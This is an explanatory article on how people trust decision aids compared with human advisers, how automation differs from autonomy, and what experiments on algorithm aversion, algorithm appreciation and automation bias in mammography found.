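# Trust in decision aids compared with trust in human decision-makers, and the line between automation and autonomy

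## What trust in a tool means, and what separates advising from acting

A decision aid is software that gives a person advice, a score or a warning and leaves the action to that person. A navigation app that suggests a route is a decision aid because the driver still chooses whether to turn. An acting system carries out the action itself, whether or not a person is watching. An automatic emergency brake is an acting system because it can stop a car before the driver reacts.

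One question about decision aids is whether people trust them more than they trust a human who does the same job. Another is where a tool that assists a person becomes a system that acts in the person's place. People who raise the second question often claim that many modern vehicles already do more than a human could control. Some disagreements about these questions arise because people use "trust" and "autonomy" in several senses, and they disappear once the senses are separated.

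### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter because someone who can check every answer without effort has no need to trust the source, and someone with nothing to lose has little reason to care.

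Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition of trust was the most cited when Lee and See wrote, call it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Others define trust as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See object that these definitions conflate attitudes, intentions and behaviour, since a person can have one without the others. They use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of following the advice or leaving the system in control.

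People can rely heavily on a tool they trust very little. A tenant whose landlord has replaced the front-door key with a phone app may have been locked out twice and expect it to happen again, but still use the app every evening because there is no other way in. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but don't, because they lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance without changing trust.

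A system's trustworthiness is how capable it actually is. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability, rising and falling with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

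Trust that is about right on average can still be of little use, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the tool's performance. Specificity is whether the person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the whole system all the time. A driver who trusts a navigation app "about 90 per cent" may be right on average, but would do better to trust it fully on motorways and hardly at all near a road that closed this morning.

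Trust in machines is hard to compare with trust in human advisers because the two rest on partly different things. The usual account is that people trust each other for their ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See adapt these for machines as performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (whether its methods suit the task) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Performance is easy to compare, because one can count a forecaster's errors and a program's errors in the same way. But a doctor can care about a patient, while a program can at most reflect the intentions of the people who made it, so benevolence is harder to compare. A patient who says "I trust the doctor more" may be judging motive rather than accuracy.

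### How researchers measure it

Trust is an attitude, so experimenters have to measure it indirectly. The simplest way is to ask people in a questionnaire how much they trust a system. Another is to let people choose between advisers, such as a program and a human expert. In other experiments, people give an answer, receive advice and answer again, and the experimenter records how much the answer changed. Studies of numerical forecasts express this change as the weight a person puts on the advice.

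These measures can give different results without anyone lying or making a mistake. Questionnaires usually measure trust in the system in general, whereas behaviour is a response to one case. A choice between advisers shows only relative trust, since a person may pick the program while thinking poorly of both. Whether people change their answer after advice depends on how sure they were of their first one, and someone who already agreed with the advice has no reason to change, however much they trust its source.

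Lee and See report a mismatch between people's attitudes to automation and their behaviour. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation, then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high for complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what the questionnaire would suggest.

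Newer work has moved towards measuring behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence. All 22 measured both overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice) in some form.

In an invented example, a clerk checks 100 invoices, each either genuine or fraudulent. The clerk writes down a verdict on each invoice, then sees a software tool's verdict and may change the answer. The tool is right in 80 of the 100 cases.

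| Clerk's first verdict | Tool's advice | Clerk's final verdict | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 |
| wrong | right | right | 12 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | right | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 |

The clerk rejected the tool's advice 8 of the 80 times it was right, so underreliance is 8/80, or 10 per cent. The clerk's final verdict matched the tool's advice 14 of the 20 times it was wrong, so overreliance is 14/20, or 70 per cent. The clerk got 78 answers right, more than the 70 they would have got alone but slightly fewer than the 80 they would have got by always following the tool.

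So the result can be good even when the rate of overreliance is high. A clerk who copied every verdict would show 100 per cent overreliance and still finish two invoices ahead. Whether copying is sensible depends on how the tool compares with the person and whether the person can tell the tool's good advice from its bad.

Cruder measures do not capture this. Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the advice. This clerk agreed 86 times. A second clerk who followed 78 pieces of right advice and 8 of wrong advice would also agree 86 times, but would finish with 90 right answers instead of 78. Eight studies reported how often people switched. The first clerk switched 16 times, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, but the total alone does not show that split.

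Even the 70 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, because in 10 of the 14 cases that count as overreliance, the clerk had made the same mistake before seeing the tool's answer. Schemmer and colleagues, whose approach 10 of the 22 studies follow, count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the tool's. In the 20 cases where the clerk started wrong and the tool was right, the clerk switched to the right answer in 12, or 60 per cent. In the 10 cases where the clerk started right and the tool was wrong, the clerk kept the right answer in 6, also 60 per cent. By this measure, the clerk is mediocre at telling good advice from bad, which is a fairer description than "overreliant".

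The four cases in which the clerk gave up a right answer because of the tool's advice are examples of automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong suggestion, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a typo that the spell-checker did not underline. In a related problem, complacency, a person watches a reliable system less and less closely. Automation bias is narrower than overreliance as experiments usually count it, because the machine must have contributed to the mistake. But it also includes errors of omission, which experiments built around explicit advice do not test.

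The evidence has other limits. In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Most real tools show their answer first, and having to form a view beforehand may well make people more careful. Twenty studies also relied on laypeople or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and seven used simulated systems. They provide only limited evidence about professionals who use a familiar tool and have a reputation to lose.

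### Three tests for autonomy

Automation is the easier term to define. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council report on air traffic control, defines it as a device or system that does all or part of a job a human operator used to do. The report accepts that, under this definition, devices stop counting as automation over time. A car's electric starter motor was automation when drivers still remembered the hand crank, but now it is just part of the car. The same has happened to the automatic lift.

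Autonomy is a disputed term. People who ask whether a machine is autonomous may be applying any of three tests.

One is the execution test, which classifies a system by who carries out the action. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, takes this approach in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, defining autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. The military terms human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop refine this by distinguishing machines that wait for a person, machines that work under a person who can step in, and machines that work where nobody can step in.

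The uncertainty test classifies a machine by how it selects its action. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, calls a system automated if it follows clear if-then-else rules, so that the same input always gives the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system reasons with probabilities to make a best guess from sensor data, and it may behave differently when given the same input again. This difference affects testing. According to *Autonomy*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, engineers can test an automated system exhaustively, but an autonomous one needs new methods of verification.

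The goal test is the most demanding. A machine passes only if it sets its own goals, which is close to what philosophers mean when they call a person autonomous. The IEEE overview does not require this, since the systems it calls autonomous pursue objectives assigned by someone else.

Three familiar machines come out very differently.

| | Carries out the action itself? | Chooses under uncertainty? | Sets its own goals? |
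|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | yes | no | no |
| Autopilot holding a set course | yes | no | no |
| Driverless taxi | yes | yes | no |

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. Nobody approves each switch, so it fully passes the execution test. It follows a single rule, and the householder chose the temperature. An autopilot that holds a course does a harder job in much the same way. It uses equations to compare where the aircraft is with where it should be, then moves the controls to correct the difference, while the pilot sets the course.

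A driverless taxi has to estimate what every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will do in the next few seconds. It has no time to compute everything, so it is in effect guessing which path is best, as Cummings describes it. The passenger still chooses the destination. The taxi's choices of lane and of when to pull out could be called small goals, but they all serve that destination. Scharre makes the same observation about cars and concludes that "autonomous" means nothing until one says which task it refers to.

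All three machines pass the execution test for autonomy, one passes the uncertainty test, and none passes the goal test. A journalist who writes about "autonomous vehicles" and a philosopher who denies that any exist can both be correct if they are using different tests.

Specialists use the uncertainty test most, but it is also the least clear-cut. Cummings and Scharre disagree about where the self-driving car belongs. Cummings treats it as a leading example of autonomy. Scharre, describing how people use the words, lists it as "automated", along with the programmable thermostat, and reserves "autonomous" for a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. The test also combines two properties that can occur separately, handling uncertainty and producing unpredictable output. A trained image classifier deals with uncertainty, yet with its settings fixed it will normally return the same output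 for the same image. A music player on shuffle varies its output, but nobody calls it autonomous. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society, Cummings writes that systems often fall somewhere between fully automated and fully autonomous. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a policy paper by Cummings for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, still sorts risk by how unpredictable a system's output is and how much harm a failure could do.

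None of the three tests covers whether a person can stop the machine. The National Research Council report calls this authority, the power to carry out functions that the human operator cannot override. A washing machine that locks its door until the cycle ends has authority over the door but almost no intelligence. Some lawyers prefer to start with the question of human control. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay about weapons for the European Society of International Law, treats the line between automation and autonomy as intractable and focuses instead on what kind and level of control people should keep.

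### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers have mostly stopped looking for a single dividing line and use scales instead. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Later writers reworded the list, and in the version that the National Research Council printed, the levels run roughly as follows.

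| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
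| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 2 to 4 describe decision aids, and from level 5 upwards the computer carries out the action. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its place in the middle of the list suggests, because a person who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but lets it happen at level 6. At level 6, a supervisor who is too distracted or overworked to respond has therefore in effect approved the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

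Speed is one reason to choose a higher level of automation. Even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, according to the 2019 essay. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in that time, so an emergency brake that waited for approval would defeat its purpose. The right level also depends on what is at stake. The National Research Council report supposes that most people would be happy with an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or above, but would want a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1.

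A single scale doesn't show which part of the job a person has handed over. A smoke alarm monitors the air and detects signs of fire, but leaves everything else to the people in the house. A garage-door opener only moves the door when someone presses a button. Both belong near the bottom of the ten levels because neither offers a choice of actions, yet they do almost entirely different work. Their failures also differ, because the owner of a silent smoke alarm may never know there was a decision to make, while a garage door that stays shut is easy to notice.

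*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by splitting the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one to a different degree, so a system has a level for each function instead of a single rank. The smoke alarm is high on the first two functions and low on the others, and the garage-door opener is high only on the last. Sheridan had also helped to write the original ten levels. One-dimensional scales are still in use, such as the levels of driving automation that carmakers quote.

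A profile describes a system better than a rank does, but it may not predict how people will perform with the system. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people ran complex industrial processes, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models were of little use in forecasting performance. They extend this criticism to all models that classify automation by types and levels.

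The four functions show why the line between advising and acting can be hard to draw. An emergency brake performs all four. A navigation app performs the first three by collecting traffic data, estimating journey times and picking a route, and the driver only steers. In a familiar town the driver can check the route against what they know and may well ignore it, but in a strange city at night the same driver will probably take every turn the app proposes. The driver has then stopped choosing the route, although the software is at level 4 in both places.

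## Forecasting experiments that compare human and algorithmic advice

Simple formulas often forecast better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a review of 20 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting outcomes such as how well students would do and which prisoners would break parole. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas beat human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. One reason is that algorithms do not have the random variation that affects human judgement, as Sunstein and Reisch point out in *In Praise of Computation* (2025).

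Experts tended not to believe that formulas had outperformed them. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to these reactions, which Daniel Kahneman described as "hostility and disbelief". The idea became widely accepted decades before anyone tested it, and the early tests gave mixed results. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. But people judging logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought a computer had produced it.

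Meehl's experts also had a stake in the answer, because they were comparing the formula with their own judgement. Their scepticism is therefore weak evidence about how someone without that stake would choose between a program and a human adviser.

### After people have seen a model err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that seeing algorithms make mistakes turns people against them. A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off, but might be reluctant to use a satnav again if it had proposed the detour. The paper's five studies tested whether people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person.

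In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of a series of real past applicants, including test scores and interview quality, and forecast the percentile at which the applicant had performed among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Each person then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

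Before this choice, the researchers randomly assigned people to a control group with no practice or to one of three groups with 15 practice rounds. In those rounds, one group made forecasts, another saw the model's forecasts, and the third did both. All three groups saw the true results.

Study 3b, the largest of the five, used the same four groups but a different task. Its 1,036 online participants forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, then chose whether to use their own forecast or a model's for a single paid forecast. Two online tutorials rerun the analysis from the original data and give the number of people in each group who chose the model. *An example data analysis* covers Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers Study 3b.

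| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most people who had not seen the model at work chose it, but most who had seen its forecasts next to the true results, which inevitably revealed errors, chose themselves. Seeing their own errors made no significant difference. People who had seen both the model's errors and their own were among the least likely to choose the model, even though, across the five studies, 83 per cent of them had just watched it do better than the human.

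In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Again, seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it, so vanity about one's own forecasts does not fully explain algorithm aversion. But they chose the model more often than the people in Study 1, whose alternative was their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues warn against reading too much into a comparison between separate experiments, but it suggests that algorithm aversion is stronger in people whom the algorithm might replace.

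Study 2 showed all 206 participants both sets of forecasts and varied how they could earn the bonus. The aversion appeared under every payment rule. It was strongest when a forecast only had to fall within 20 percentiles of the truth, because the easier target made people more confident in themselves without changing their view of the model.

Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants in Study 1 an average of 40 cents, since the model would have earned them $1.78 and their own forecasts $1.38. But earning $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that the model came within 5 percentiles less than one time in five. In the practice rounds, its forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles, and the participants' by 27. A person who watched 15 of the model's forecasts therefore saw it miss most of the time, by margins only slightly smaller than their own.

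Study 3b is a harder test of the theory because the model's average error was about half the participants' (4.3 places in the ranking, against 8.3). Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but by about 14 percentage points, compared with 40 in Study 1. The model's bigger lead may have reduced the effect, although the two studies also differed in their participants, task and payment. In Study 3a, a smaller version with 410 people, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only those who had seen the model perform better.

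Some of the lost confidence was a correction of unrealistic expectations. People in Study 3b who had neither practised nor seen the model's forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got 2. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, which was still far too high. People who had practised also expected less of themselves, estimating 8 instead of 17, so on this measure they learned from their own mistakes as well as from the model's.

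Seeing the model perform lowered people's general confidence in it in all four studies that made the comparison, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. When people were equally confident in both, most chose the human.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right. This counts against the explanation that people choose human forecasters because they want a perfect answer and think only a human can give one. Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti supports a related explanation. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports their finding that people will accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast in return for a higher chance of a very good one. Human forecasters offer both because their accuracy varies more.

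About a third of the people in Study 1 who had seen no forecasts also chose their own over the model's, so seeing a model make errors cannot be the only reason people reject it. The main result has been replicated in one published study, which is little for such a widely cited paper. *Replication report resources*, from the same tutorial site as the Study 3b analysis, reports that Jung and Seiter (2021) reran Study 3b and found an effect of similar size.

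### The same advice under two labels

Someone who chooses their own forecast over an algorithm's may distrust algorithms, or may think highly of their own opinion. People also discount advice from other people. Logg and colleagues separated these explanations by giving all participants the same advice but telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

They measured the effect with weight on advice, which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice:

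weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight people give advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their first estimate toward it. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds and is advised 163, changing the answer to 152 covers 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45, while changing it to 149 gives 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. The researchers counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is usually to average the two estimates, a weight of 0.5. In practice, people move only about 30 to 35 per cent of the way.

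Experiment 1A used this photograph task with 202 people. The advice was 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when the label mentioned an algorithm and 0.30 when it mentioned participants in a past experiment. Both labels were true because the advice was an average of many people's guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

This preference, which Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation, also appeared in matters of taste. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, algorithmic advice got a weight of 0.37 and human advice 0.21. When 286 people guessed how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, algorithmic advice got 0.38 and human advice 0.26. The researchers then asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, to predict the outcome of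 the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it had got about 0.11 less.

The human advice in these comparisons came from ordinary participants in earlier studies, who had no special knowledge of songs or strangers' weights. The results show that people prefer an algorithm's advice to that of a group of amateurs, but not whether they would prefer it to advice from a doctor or an experienced forecaster.

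People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithmic advice drew on estimates from 314. The ideal weight was therefore about 0.5 for the human advice and about 1 for the algorithmic advice. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they favored the algorithm but fell further short of the ideal with it than with the human advice.

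In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues tested how much people's choice of an algorithm depends on the alternative. They used the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues but didn't show participants how well the model performed. When the alternative was another participant, 88 per cent chose to bet on the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant.

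Experiment 4 compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government. Everyone answered the photograph question and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would trigger its departure from the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals' behaviour was closer to a general reluctance to take advice than to algorithm aversion, though they still made little use of the algorithmic advice. Among people who received advice labelled as algorithmic, the online participants forecast more accurately than the professionals.

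The accuracy finding calls for some caution because it depends on three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. That advice gave a 12 per cent chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. People who ignored that advice may have forecast more accurately. The two groups also differed in much more than expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, compared with about half of the online group.

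### Why both findings can be true

The two papers have opposite titles, but they tested different situations.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the algorithm | Usually oneself; in Study 4, another participant | Usually other people; in Experiment 3, oneself for half the participants |
| Feedback on accuracy | Three of the four groups had some; two saw the algorithm's results | None |
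| Measure | All-or-nothing choice | Usually how far people moved towards the advice |

Feedback is the main explanation for the difference. People in Study 1 who knew nothing about the model's record mostly chose it over their own judgment, as people did in Experiment 3. People in Study 4 who saw the model's mistakes became less willing to choose it, even when the alternative was a stranger. In these experiments, seeing the algorithm err turned a majority for it into a majority against it. Changing the alternative affected how many people chose the algorithm, as the gap between 88 and 66 per cent shows, but did not reverse the majority.

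The measures also make the results look further apart than they are. If people move 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's advice, while others move only 30 per cent towards the same advice from people, that counts as evidence of appreciation. But the first group still gave their own opinion more weight than the algorithm's advice. If they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, they might well choose their own, which would count as evidence of aversion.

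Much of the apparent conflict comes from how other researchers have cited the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues give examples of later articles that treat it as proof that people generally trust humans more than computers. Dietvorst and colleagues claimed only that seeing an algorithm err makes people less likely to choose it. That may not always hold, since in a 1999 experiment that Logg and colleagues mention, people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make a mistake.

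Which situation is more typical depends on the decision. Someone who takes a forecast about climate change or a distant election cannot check it for years, and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have done. Algorithm appreciation is a plausible starting point in such cases. Someone who uses a weather app, however, regularly sees its forecasts turn out wrong. No experiment in either paper lasted longer than a single session, so the results cannot show whether the damage from an early mistake fades as a tool's record grows.

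### What the average preference looks like

By 2025, researchers had run enough experiments for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. Most of these report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers typically vary. For example, if people rate a human adviser 4.5 out of 7 on average and an AI adviser 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, then d = (4.2 − 4.5) ÷ 1.5 = −0.2. In these studies, a negative d means people preferred the human.

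A d of −0.2 is a small difference. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) gives a formula for converting d into a probability. If the ratings are normally distributed, the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a d of −0.2, this chance is 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no preference.

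*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It attributes the conflicting results to people preferring AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment. *Not all AI is created equal* (*International Journal of Research in Marketing*, 2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments with about 76,000 participants. Li and colleagues pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants.

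| Meta-analysis | Average d | Chance that a rating of AI beats a rating of a human |
|---|---|---|
| *AI aversion or appreciation?*, where AI seems more capable and personalisation unnecessary | 0.27 | 58% |
| *AI aversion or appreciation?*, all other cases | −0.50 | 36% |
| *Not all AI is created equal* | −0.21 | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | −0.15 | 46% |

Both overall averages show a slight preference for humans, but they probably draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The individual effects in Li and colleagues' collection range from −2.04, an overwhelming preference for humans, to 1.53, an overwhelming preference for AI, and very little of that variation is due to chance. The average of −0.15 is therefore little help in predicting what people will think of a particular tool.

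Calling a negative d "AI aversion" also overstates the evidence. Algorithm aversion in the strict sense means preferring human judgement when the algorithm is at least as good. Dietvorst and colleagues could show this because they knew how accurate both forecasters were. A meta-analysis of preferences includes studies in which the human may be better, or in which nobody knows which is better. For example, someone who would rather discuss a family quarrel with a friend than with a program may not be making a mistake.

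The *Psychological Bulletin* paper partly addresses this problem by accounting for perceived capability. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each context on how capable they thought AI was and how much the task needed personalisation. People tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu stresses that people appreciate AI only when they see it as capable and see personalisation as unnecessary, so even a capable system will put them off if they want someone to treat their case as unique.

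The theory fits Logg and colleagues' photograph task well, because guessing a stranger's weight doesn't require personal treatment. It fits their attraction experiment less well. Matching two people seems personal, yet participants still preferred the algorithm, perhaps because the couple were strangers to them. The coders' ratings are another weak point. People like AI in the contexts where the coders thought it capable, but those contexts also differ in other ways, including how much is at stake.

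*Not all AI is created equal* found more negative responses to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management, where AI improves productivity. This finding is relevant to vehicles, but it averages many kinds of experiment and does not show how people feel about a particular car. The paper also found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a physical form, whereas the *Psychological Bulletin* paper found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. The two papers used different samples and methods, and subgroup conclusions are usually the least stable part of a meta-analysis.

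The evidence on change over time is more consistent. *Not all AI is created equal* found that the preference for humans shrank towards zero in the most recent years, particularly when people judged performance or competence. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 on the d scale with each year of publication. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. Many of the experiments also predate the conversational advisers that people now use every day, so a long-run average probably overstates today's reluctance.

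*Not all AI is created equal* reports smaller effects in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion may come from the way researchers ask the question. When Sunstein and Reisch asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, the answers split about evenly. Many people shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

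### Advice, action and who has to live with the result

Li and colleagues also sorted the AI systems in their collection into advisory ones, which give advice that people are free to ignore, and performative ones, which act with little or no human intervention. This is close to the distinction between decision aids and systems that act. Of the 287 effects, 134 concerned advisory systems and 153 concerned performative ones.

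People accepted performative systems, which act, less than systems that advise. The difference was 0.335 on the d scale after the researchers adjusted for other features of the system, the task, the participants and the method. By their formula, that difference lowers an even chance to about 41 per cent. Without the adjustments it was 0.171, so its size depends on which features are held constant. The comparison is also between separate experiments, so the two kinds of system may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

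Perceived capability affected acceptance more than whether the AI advised or acted. Acceptance was 0.475 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human at the task. If these effects add up, as the statistical model assumes, people would accept an acting system they considered more capable than a human slightly more readily than an adviser they did not consider more capable. People accepted AI less in moral decisions (by 0.204) and in tasks involving sensitive personal data (by 0.228), and more when accurate answers earned them a reward (by 0.360). Human-like features such as a face or a chatty manner lowered acceptance by 0.376. Explaining how a system works made no detectable difference, although only 7 of the 287 effects came from tests of this.

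*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) helps explain why people might be wary of systems that act. In three experiments, a total of 841 participants compared human and algorithmic agents that would make financial or romantic decisions for them. The agents varied in how much control they left to the participant and how good their results were. The researchers found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Participants cared about both control and results, and balanced them differently depending on the kind of decision. Handing a decision to a human broker also means giving up control, so some of the reluctance that Li and colleagues measured may be about delegation rather than machines.

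The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that divides people differently, into bystanders, who only judge advice, and decision-makers, who have to decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter was remote from their own lives. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans when they did not have to act on them, but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human had recommended.

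*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) supports the finding about bystanders. Participants judged answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. The finding about decision-makers is harder to reconcile with Logg and colleagues, whose participants revised their own answers after receiving advice and moved them further towards an algorithm's advice than a human's. Guessing a man's weight from a photograph has little to do with a participant's own life, which would explain a weaker preference for humans but not a preference for algorithms. The division between bystanders and decision-makers also leaves out people who neither judge the advice nor choose whether to follow it, such as loan applicants whose bank uses a score.

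If people are more reluctant when they have to act, surveys that only ask for an opinion will overstate how acceptable AI advice is in use. Two of the other meta-analyses also suggest this reluctance. The *Psychological Bulletin* paper found stronger appreciation in what people said than in what they did. In Li and colleagues' data, the simple averages for attitudes and behaviour were close (−0.12 and −0.17), but after adjustment, acceptance was 0.266 lower in studies that measured behaviour.

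Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), cited by Schaap and colleagues, found that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Someone who says they prefer advice from a human forecaster may therefore follow a program's advice just as closely.

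## How clinicians use medical decision aids

Doctors are a good group for studying how experts use advice. Most of the medical software they consult leaves the decision to them, they are trained to work without it, and a biopsy or the course of the illness often shows whether the doctor's judgment or the software's advice was correct.

### Wrong suggestions in image reading

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, which runs from 1 and 2 (benign) through 3 (uncertain) to 4 and 5 (suspicious). The grade helps determine the patient's next step. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade from a simulated AI system that was presented as real. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave it credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

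| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which also reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most of the grades wrong.

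None of the groups copied every suggestion. When the suggested grade was correct, inexperienced readers still misgraded about a fifth of the mammograms. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have graded about 25 of the 40 test mammograms correctly, the middle group about 26 and the most experienced 28 or 29. Copying every suggestion would have produced 28 correct grades. Like the clerk with the invoices, the two less experienced groups rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice, and they would have graded more mammograms correctly by copying.

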